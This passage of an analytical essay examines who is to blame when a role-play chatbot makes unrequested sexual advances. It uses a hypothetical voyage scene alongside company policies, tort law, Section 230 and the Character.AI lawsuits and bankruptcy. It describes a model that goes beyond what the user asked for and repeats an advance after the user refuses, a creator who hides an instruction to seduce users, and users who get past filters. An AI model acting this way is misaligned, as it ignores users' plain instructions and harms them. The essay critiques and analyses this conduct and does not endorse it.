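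Responsibility is hard to assign because each party can blame another. The creator can say that "devoted" was harmless until the model misinterpreted it, the developer that the platform should have tested the character, and the platform that it did not write the description or train the model. If the sexual advance depended on all of these factors, each party can say that its own part would have been harmless alone.

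One reply is that blame doesn't have to add up to 100 percent. If two people steal a piano that neither could carry alone, each is fully responsible for the theft, and a third accomplice wouldn't reduce their guilt. A platform therefore can't reduce its responsibility just by showing that the developer was also careless.

Someone also has to answer for how the layers work together, and the platform is best placed to do so because it combines them for every conversation and can read them all. Kieserman and colleagues point out that a role-play platform's own system generates the text that may do harm, whereas older sites such as fan-fiction archives host stories their users wrote. The platform can't review each reply before the model writes it, but it can audit replies afterwards to see which characters make advances that nobody asked for.

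### The responsibility gap

Matthias concluded that nobody is responsible for some acts of a learning machine. A programmer who writes software line by line can find and correct every mistake, but a neural network stores what it has learned in weights that nobody can read directly, so its makers can only infer what it will do by testing it. Some machines also keep learning by trial and error after their makers have sold them, and have to make mistakes to improve.

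One of Matthias's examples is an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted or prevented this, because the lift had adjusted its own program to the traffic in the building. Matthias argues that as makers lose control, the machine's surroundings gain influence, and nobody controls those either. It would be unjust to blame people for acts they couldn't control, and he thinks giving up such machines isn't realistic. He calls the result a responsibility gap.

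Matthias's argument doesn't apply easily to a role-play model, because the weights don't change during the conversation and the company can test the same model before selling it. Such testing gives the company statistical knowledge of how the model behaves, but Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge in a footnote. Knowing that 97 percent of lifts run within 1 percent of their best performance, he says, doesn't guarantee that a particular lift won't fail, so it doesn't help in deciding who is responsible.

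Matthias has a point about any single advance, since nobody at the platform decided to make it happen at turn 13. But if the platform knows that 32 in every 100 replies to this scene contain an advance, it did decide to offer a product with that rate. In another footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. He treats this as separate from responsibility for the failure itself, but it is most of the complaint for the user at turn 13.

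Matthias also assumes that society needs these machines. His examples of tasks that simpler programs can't do include planetary exploration, traffic control and automated medical diagnosis. Society could much more easily do without a chatbot that flirts with people who asked for an adventure. If a company can't control when its characters make advances, it can offer romance only to people who ask for it and use a more cautious model for everyone else.

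A smaller gap remains after these objections. Suppose a platform has tested the mapmaker in thousands of scenes, reduced unrequested advances to one in 10,000 replies, and provided a working stop control. With enough users, someone will still receive an unrequested advance. This is more like another of Matthias's examples, in which a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a hole because of a sandstorm and the long signal delay. In that case nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss. The platform still owes that user an explanation and should try to fix the problem, but it doesn't deserve much resentment.

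### How people assign blame

Philosophers' conditions for moral responsibility may not match the judgments people make. Kieserman and colleagues summarise earlier research in which people blamed different parties for different kinds of product. When a customer-service chatbot fails, people may blame the company that uses it, as they would for any other poor service. In a study of people who had romantic relationships with Replika, those who had problems in the relationship tended to blame the developers. Users of recommendation systems blame "the algorithm" more than the company that owns it.

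In 2016, hostile users on social media quickly got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce offensive messages, some of them sexual. The public response was different in this case, as some people shifted the blame from Microsoft to those users or to Tay itself.

These findings suggest that people blame whoever seems to be in control. A service chatbot seems to be part of its company, while Tay seemed to be an unruly character whom strangers had led into bad behavior. If so, people may blame a companion app less for its advances the more its characters seem like independent people, even though the company has the same control over them. However, the studies covered different products and different failures, so the type of product may not explain the difference.

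The Replika reviews are weak evidence on this question. The researchers say that numerous users explicitly blamed the company, but they placed only 21 of the 800 reviews (2.6 percent) in their category for criticism of the company. Some complaints about subscription offers also attacked the company. Many other reviews only described what the chatbot had done, which doesn't show whom the users held responsible.

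An experiment could separate these influences by showing randomly assigned groups the same transcript with one detail changed, such as whether the user had refused, the company had given a warning, or a stranger had written the character. If participants blamed the user just as much when a hidden instruction had told the model to seduce the user, that would support Elish's concern. But the experiment would only show how people assign blame, and they might assign it badly.

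### Five versions of the mapmakers

At turn 12 the user explicitly asks the model to write the mapmakers' night together, and the model does. The user is responsible for that choice, but nobody is to blame, because writing a love scene between two fictional adults wrongs no one. That changes if the model goes well beyond the request, for instance by adding violence to a tender scene. The platform is then responsible for the violence, because the user didn't ask for it.

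In the original case, the cue was ambiguous. The user controlled the clasped hand but had no reason to expect an advance, so they aren't to blame. Whether the platform is to blame depends on what it knew or could easily have found out. If advances follow such gestures a third of the time, and a suitable model would have made them one time in twenty, the platform should have noticed and is substantially to blame. If they follow one time in 10,000, the advance was closer to an accident, though the user sees the same transcript in both cases.

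Suppose the creator presents the mapmaker as an adventure character but privately instructs her to seduce the user whatever the user says. The creator has control and knowledge, and has misled people about what they are choosing. That makes the creator far more responsible than one who innocently wrote "devoted". The platform shares the blame if it lets creators keep such instructions private and never checks them. Kieserman and colleagues suggest letting users hide characters that creators clearly intend for intimacy, or adding tags with warnings. If the platform had such tags and the creator deliberately chose the wrong one, the creator would bear more of the blame.

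Suppose a user writes a compliment, a shared blanket and a locked cabin into a role-play, then has her character wait to see what her rival, played by the model, will dare to do. When the rival makes an advance, the user posts only that reply and says it came from nowhere. She foresaw the advance and worked to produce it, so she is responsible for it, and her complaint is dishonest. A journalist who wrote the same messages and published all of them would have caused the advance in the same way, but would be less to blame because she hadn't deceived the public. In either case, the messages might also expose a weak safeguard, which the platform would still have to fix.

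**The model continues after a refusal.** After the advance at turn 13, the user asks in brackets for no romance and a return to the voyage. At turn 16 the model makes another advance. The user has done everything that could be expected, and the creator is to blame only if the description told the model to persist. The platform is mostly responsible because it sold a role-play product that didn't follow a plain instruction. The developer shares responsibility if it knew the model was generally bad at following refusals and didn't warn the platform.

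### Blame for the repetition

The first advance and the repetition should be judged separately, because the user may have refused in between. The platform can defend the first advance, at turn 13, by saying that the scene was unclear and that some people would have welcomed romance, but it can't say this about the repetition at turn 16 if the user has refused. Even someone who explicitly requested the first scene can refuse another, and would then have the same complaint as someone who never wanted any.

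In the original story, the user redirects the scene but never says no. The platform might argue that its model misread the user, which is a better excuse here than it would be after a bracketed refusal. It is still not a very good one, because people often decline by changing the subject and the platform could have tested for this. The platform is most to blame if the model continues after a refusal, less if it continues after a hint, and least if it makes a first advance after an ambiguous cue.

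A company is more to blame when its model repeats a sexual advance after the user says no than when it makes the first one, even though the model's prior may explain less of the repetition. The earlier text that makes another advance more likely came from the product, and the user has been steering away from sexual content. The company can also more easily foresee that some users will say no than how a model will interpret a clasped hand, so it has less excuse for not testing how the model responds to a refusal.

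The Replika researchers base their proposals on affirmative consent, which feminist writers describe as voluntary, informed, specific, unburdensome and open to withdrawal. They suggest a reliable safeword, limits that users set at the start, and a memory that keeps those limits in later conversations. The requirement that consent be unburdensome is especially relevant to turn 16. A user who has to refuse four times, downvote each reply and then search the settings can technically withdraw consent, but the platform has made it burdensome to do so.

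A single failure doesn't prove that the platform was careless. If its stop control works 999 times in 1,000 and it investigates the exception, the user at turn 16 may have been unlucky. If the control fails one time in ten and the platform has complaints about it on file, the platform is to blame for the repeated failures, even if the user originally asked for romance.

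## What company rules, contracts and the law say

A platform can be to blame for the advance at turn 16 without breaking any rule that the user could enforce. Developers publish rules for how their models should behave, but seldom promise users anything in them. Terms of service bind the user and mostly protect the company. That leaves the general law on products, negligence and misleading sales, which predates role-play with language models.

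### What companies allow in adult fiction

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Character.AI and xAI (the maker of Grok) all ban sexual content involving minors, whatever the user says. Their rules on sexual fiction about adults differ widely. Companies revise these rules often, so the table gives the year of each version.

| Company | Sexual content in fiction about adults | What unlocks it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | Allowed where the context suits it, such as creative writing | A suitable context; there is no separate adult mode |
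| Anthropic (2025) | Policy bars explicit scenes and erotic chat | Nothing |
| Meta (2026) | Muse may hold sexual conversations with adults | The user chooses them, and their intensity |
| Character.AI (2025) | Romance allowed, explicit scenes filtered | Nothing |
| xAI (2025) | Allowed, including dark themes | An adult user, and for some features a special mode |

Meta's instruction to Muse comes closest to a rule on unrequested content, because a model breaks it by going beyond the intensity the user chose. A 2024 OpenAI draft, which Brown quoted in a newsletter for the magazine Reason, told the assistant not to serve content unsuitable for a professional setting, such as "erotica, extreme gore, slurs, and unsolicited profanity". The word "unsolicited" applied only to profanity, so the draft ruled out erotica even if the user had asked for it.

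OpenAI loosened its rules on sexual content in February 2025, and Fortune (2025) reports that the company called this a move away from "AI paternalism". *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, by Wilkins, quotes the revised Model Spec as stating that "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited". But the blogger Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, describes a separate category of "sensitive" content, including erotica, which the model may write only in appropriate contexts. Whether the model may write erotica therefore depends on the setting, and the user's request is just one part of that setting.

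Two tie-breaking rules in Zvi's outline are more useful for the mapmakers. When instructions have equal authority, an explicit one takes priority over an implicit one. If that doesn't settle the conflict, the later instruction takes priority. At turn 13, the user's explicit request for an adventure therefore outweighs anything the clasped hand implied. By turn 16, the user has also written two messages about the voyage, and nothing they have written since the advance suggests they want romance.

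If the platform passes on the creator's description as a developer message, the tie-breakers don't apply between the creator and the user, because developer messages outrank user messages. The word "devoted" would then have more authority than the user's messages about the reef. It would still be a weak justification for the advance, because describing a character as devoted isn't a request for sex.

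OpenAI calls the Model Spec its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). A user would struggle to sue over a model's departure from it, because a company's description of how it wants a model to behave isn't normally a promise to each customer. A lawyer could still use it as evidence of what OpenAI thought reasonable.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) bind the user. They list what "you cannot use our services for", including sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content. "Non-consensual intimate content" usually means sexual images of real people who never agreed to them, so that rule doesn't protect a user who didn't want a love scene.

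### OpenAI's adult mode

A company could avoid some disputes by asking adults in advance whether they want sexual content. OpenAI planned to let age-verified users have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, but in March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI would no longer release such a chatbot. According to the lifestyle magazine InsideHook, the reported reasons included employees' reluctance to build it and some investors' concerns. The magazine itself suggests that 14 California lawsuits blaming ChatGPT for injuries or suicides may also have influenced the decision.

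By September 2026 OpenAI still hadn't released an adult content option for ChatGPT. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) describes the idea as still under study, with no launch date, and says the existing limits on erotic content remain in force. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI abandoned or postponed the plan.

An adult mode wouldn't have settled the mapmakers dispute, because a user who turns it on can still ask for an adventure and expect to get one.

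### What terms of service can and can't do

Terms of service commonly make users responsible for the model's words as well as their own. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have defined "content" as both the user's input and the model's output, and made the user responsible for all of it. Read literally, such a clause makes the user responsible for the advance at turn 13.

The clause has the sensible purpose of making users responsible if, for example, they have a chatbot write a false accusation about a neighbour and then publish it. Some terms require the user to cover the company's legal costs. Terms also let a company close accounts, as Latitude did when it banned AI Dungeon players.

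A contract clause that assigns responsibility for output to the user doesn't show that the user wrote, requested or caused it. The clause also doesn't bind people who never accepted it, such as a state attorney general. A court may refuse to enforce it even against the user if the company put it behind a link that nobody had to open. American courts generally won't let a company use a contract to escape liability for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, and many won't let it disclaim liability for injuries from a defective product. British law doesn't let a business exclude liability to consumers for death or personal injury caused by its negligence.

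Other clauses may affect the user more. Many American companies require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator individually, and cap what they can recover. American courts usually enforce arbitration clauses. Hardly anyone will start an arbitration over one unwanted sexual scene, so a platform could produce thousands of them without ever having to defend itself.

### What a user would have to prove

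The main legal routes look like this in simplified form. The details vary from one American state to another.

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Useful evidence from the mapmakers case |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the lack of it caused harm | How often a comparison model makes advances; whether the stop control works |
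| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a risk, and an adequate warning would have prevented the harm | Earlier complaints; what the user saw on signing up |
| Negligence | The company owed the user reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused harm | Records of testing and of what followed each complaint |
| Consumer protection | The company misled customers about something that mattered to them, or treated them unfairly | Advertisements; settings that didn't do what they promised |

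Resampling is most useful for a claim that the product's design was defective. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that many courts follow, sets the test as whether a reasonable alternative design would have made the product safer. The comparison model could be that alternative. If the platform could have used a model that made advances in 5 percent of replies to this scene instead of 32 percent, that supports the user's claim. The user also has to show that the other model can write a love story on request, or the platform will argue that it isn't a reasonable alternative.

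A stricter version of the same product is also useful evidence in court, because a company that already offers one would find it hard to claim that nobody could build it. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with tighter limits on explicit sexual content. Elgan (2026) argues in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that the company can evidently switch harmful features off and chooses to leave them on for adults. This criticism is too sweeping, because many adults want what the teenagers' version leaves out.

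A warning that characters may make sexual advances at any time weakens a claim that the company failed to warn users. But it also shows that the company knew about the problem, which helps a user argue that the design was bad and that the company should have fixed it instead of only warning about it.

The biggest obstacle for most adults is proving a harm that the law compensates. Claims about defective products mainly cover physical injury and damaged property, and American courts are cautious about compensating distress without physical injury. An adult who closed the app in annoyance at turn 13 probably has no loss that such claims would cover. Someone with a diagnosed illness has a stronger claim, but has to prove that the advances caused the illness, and re-running the conversation can't show that.

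Consumer protection law suits the ordinary complaint better. If a company sells a "friend" setting and the chatbot keeps flirting, as some Replika users reported, the customer didn't get what the company advertised. The customer may get only a refund, but a state can often act without proving that any one customer was injured, and it can ask a court to make the company change the product.

In the United States, laws against sexual harassment mostly cover workplaces, schools and housing, so they don't fit AI role-play well. Martone (2025), in *AI is Sexually Harassing Our Kids. Here's How Legislators Can Stop It*, proposes a new right to sue developers, modelled on those laws, for repeated explicit messages and unsolicited explicit images. Turn 16 might qualify as a repeated message, but turn 13 alone probably wouldn't. Martone also suggests using the Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law that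 makes platforms remove intimate images published without consent. That law concerns images of identifiable people, so it wouldn't apply to a written advance by a fictional mapmaker.

### The defence that the user misused the product

A company may argue that the user caused the problem by using the product in a way the company never intended. OpenAI did so in November 2025, when it responded to a lawsuit over a teenager's death by saying he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms. Meta made the same argument outside court when it called the Wall Street Journal's tests "manipulative".

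In most American states, the misuse defence depends on whether the company could have foreseen the use. A chair maker should expect people to stand on chairs, even if the label says not to. A role-play company should likewise expect users to write about affection, rivalry and clasped hands, so nothing the user did in the mapmakers role-play looks like misuse. A user who disguises a forbidden request to get past a filter is in a weaker position, although companies know that people do this.

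A user's misuse can still reduce what they recover, even if it was foreseeable. In many states, juries divide fault by percentage. If a jury sets the damages at $10,000 and finds the user 20 percent at fault, the user gets $8,000. In many of these states, a user who was mostly at fault gets nothing, and a few places bar the claim if the user was even slightly negligent.

When a jury divides fault by percentage, the percentages must add up to 100, although shares of moral blame don't have to. The jury can't simply use the causal shares estimated by resampling, because it has to decide who acted carelessly. A user who wrote a warm thank-you was not at fault, even if the message made the sexual content more likely.

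### Whose words the immunity covers

American websites have strong protection when other people post harmful text. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". If a user posts a libel on a forum, the victim can generally sue the user but not the forum.

The protection depends on the words coming from someone else. The law counts anyone who helped create or develop the information, "in whole or in part", as a provider of it. In the mapmakers case, the creator wrote "charming and devoted" and the user wrote turn 12. The platform therefore has a reasonable claim to immunity for hosting the creator's description, but a much weaker one for turn 13, because its own model wrote that text.

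A company could argue that a model only rearranges what users and authors have written, as a search engine does when it shows an extract from a page. This is plausible when a chatbot repeats a user's sentence word for word, but hard to believe when it makes a sexual advance that appears nowhere in the context. During a 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch of the US Supreme Court suggested that text an AI composes would fall outside the protection, but this was a passing remark, not a ruling.

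In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small Canadian case, a tribunal ordered the airline to pay a customer because its website chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind American courts, and a false statement about fares is easier to judge than a scene in a story.

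### Two cases against Character.AI

The court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* could have answered several of these questions. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the US Constitution protects the chatbot's words as speech.

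In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She said she wasn't prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage, so the company could argue the point again with more evidence. That is narrower than Martone's report that she rejected the argument that chatbots have free speech rights. She also allowed the product claims insofar as they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expression in its conversations. The company hadn't relied on Section 230, so she didn't rule on it.

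By that reasoning, a user would do better to complain about the missing stop control than about the content of the mapmaker's advance, because the control is a product feature that a judge can assess without deciding what a story may contain. The user could more easily base this complaint on the repeated advance at turn 16 than on the first one.

Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, settled the case in January 2026, according to NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"*, a republished Reuters report. As a result, no jury tested any of this. Other lawyers can still cite Conway's ruling to support their arguments, but it comes from one trial judge, who had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true.

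Kentucky's case against the company was still open in October. Law360's *Kentucky AG's lawsuit over chatbot safety* reports that the state sued under consumer protection and product-liability law, calling Character.AI a "defective and unreasonably dangerous product". The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit says the complaint also alleges that it lacks meaningful age checks and effective filters. Much of the complaint concerns children, but the design claim would apply similarly to an adult whose filter failed.

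On 7 October 2026 the state filed an unredacted version, which quotes harmful replies from 2025. According to NDTV, it is unclear how the chats were produced. They could be customers' conversations or an investigator's tests. A staged test is enough to show that the product can fail, provided the state discloses what the tester typed, but the state needs a real user to show that the product hurt someone in Kentucky.

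The filing includes a March 2025 email in which a user reported a chatbot's abusive replies to Character.AI's help centre. The email doesn't prove what led to the replies, but even without a full transcript, it shows that someone had told the company about them, which makes a later claim of ignorance harder to believe.

Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried the platform and couldn't reproduce the behaviour. This is weak evidence of how the platform behaved in 2025, because the company had since restricted open-ended chats for minors and added tools for users in crisis.

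Ryan reports in *Character.AI Could Sell Millions of Private Chats* that the New York attorney general's office recorded 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of testing on accounts registered to children. That is about 13 an hour, too many to attribute to chance. But the total covers several kinds of harm, and without the testers' messages we can't tell how many of the interactions the chatbot started. Character.AI disputed the office's account of its safety practices.

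### New laws in California and Europe

California's Senate Bill 243, an early law specifically about companion chatbots, has been in force since January 2026. It requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take measures against certain sexual content. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. These requirements don't forbid an unrequested sexual advance to an adult who knows they are talking to a chatbot.

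Qazinform's *Character.AI data sale faces growing opposition from U.S. states* lists chatbot safety laws in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut that are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. California's Senate Bill 243 was already in force, so the state seems to have added to its rules.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive may help injured users more, because it deals with the problem of evidence. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. The claimant has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless.

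A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. In the mapmakers case, that might include the hidden instructions, the test results and the logs. If the company doesn't comply with the order, the court presumes the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. Martone mentions the presumption without these conditions, which makes it sound more favorable to claimants than it is.

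The directive also bars companies from using contracts, including terms of service, to exclude this liability. But it compensates psychological harm only if the harm is medically recognised, so an adult who was merely upset by turn 13 would get nothing. Martone also hoped for a separate AI Liability Directive, but the European Commission had announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw that proposal.

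Replika's maker, Luka, has faced regulators mainly over data and children. Italy's data protection authority fined it €5 million in 2025, saying it lacked a proper legal basis for processing users' data and effective age checks. The decision didn't address whether an unrequested advance wrongs an adult. In the same year, a coalition of American attorneys general wrote to Luka, Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and others. According to the State of Connecticut, they asked for measures including safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings. The letter created no new legal duty, but companies that received it will find it harder to claim that later complaints were unexpected.

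### Who keeps the chat logs

Almost every claim described here needs records the company holds. Character.AI's bankruptcy raises the question of what happens to those records when a company fails. Character.AI filed on 12 October 2026, after losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*.

Reports that Character.ai is selling users' chats are broadly right, though the company objects to that description. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), its statement of 2 December, says that Smirks and Pangs is buying the platform to keep it running, and that chat histories will move with it so users can keep their accounts. Accounts of users under 18 won't transfer. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that the venture fund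 Octave is behind the buyer, and that non-cash terms raise the value of the bid to $32 million. Disney is separately paying $20 million for a technology licence and some of the company's legal claims.

The sale wasn't final in early December. The judge had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026) reports that the states and a consumer data watchdog had asked for another week.

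Both sides of the dispute over selling Character.AI users' chats can quote the company's privacy policy. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* quotes the policy's statement that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the policy also allows the company to disclose chat transcripts in connection with a sale of the business. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the transfer. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) reports their objection that the contract doesn't require the buyer to honour the old privacy policy or users' deletion requests.

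The objections are mostly about privacy, but the sale could also affect evidence. Re-running a disputed conversation requires the chat, the exact model version and the hidden instructions. The sale includes the company's AI models, but the buyer has little commercial reason to keep old versions working. Disney had hired most of the staff by the autumn, so the people who could explain how the system worked in 2025 may no longer work for the company.

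Some of the records would also show what the company knew. IBTimes UK reports that the planned sale included the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. The states say bidders received information about safety failures that the court hasn't seen, which would mean potential buyers know more about the product's faults than the people who say it harmed them.

American law requires a company to preserve relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit, and a judge can penalise one that destroys it. The prospect of a penalty deters a company less when it is about to cease to exist. Bankruptcy also pauses most private lawsuits, though states can usually keep enforcing their laws, and a court can let the buyer take the business free of old claims. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, called the sale a "guise to eviscerate legal liability", according to Ryan.

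Users who want to keep their chats from the buyer can delete their accounts, but this may destroy the only record of what a character wrote to them. Anyone considering a complaint should export the data first, which CBS News says the app and website allow. An export is unlikely to include the creator's private instructions or the platform's own. A judge could protect both privacy and evidence by having a neutral custodian keep a sealed copy of the full records and open a user's records only at that user's request or under a court order.
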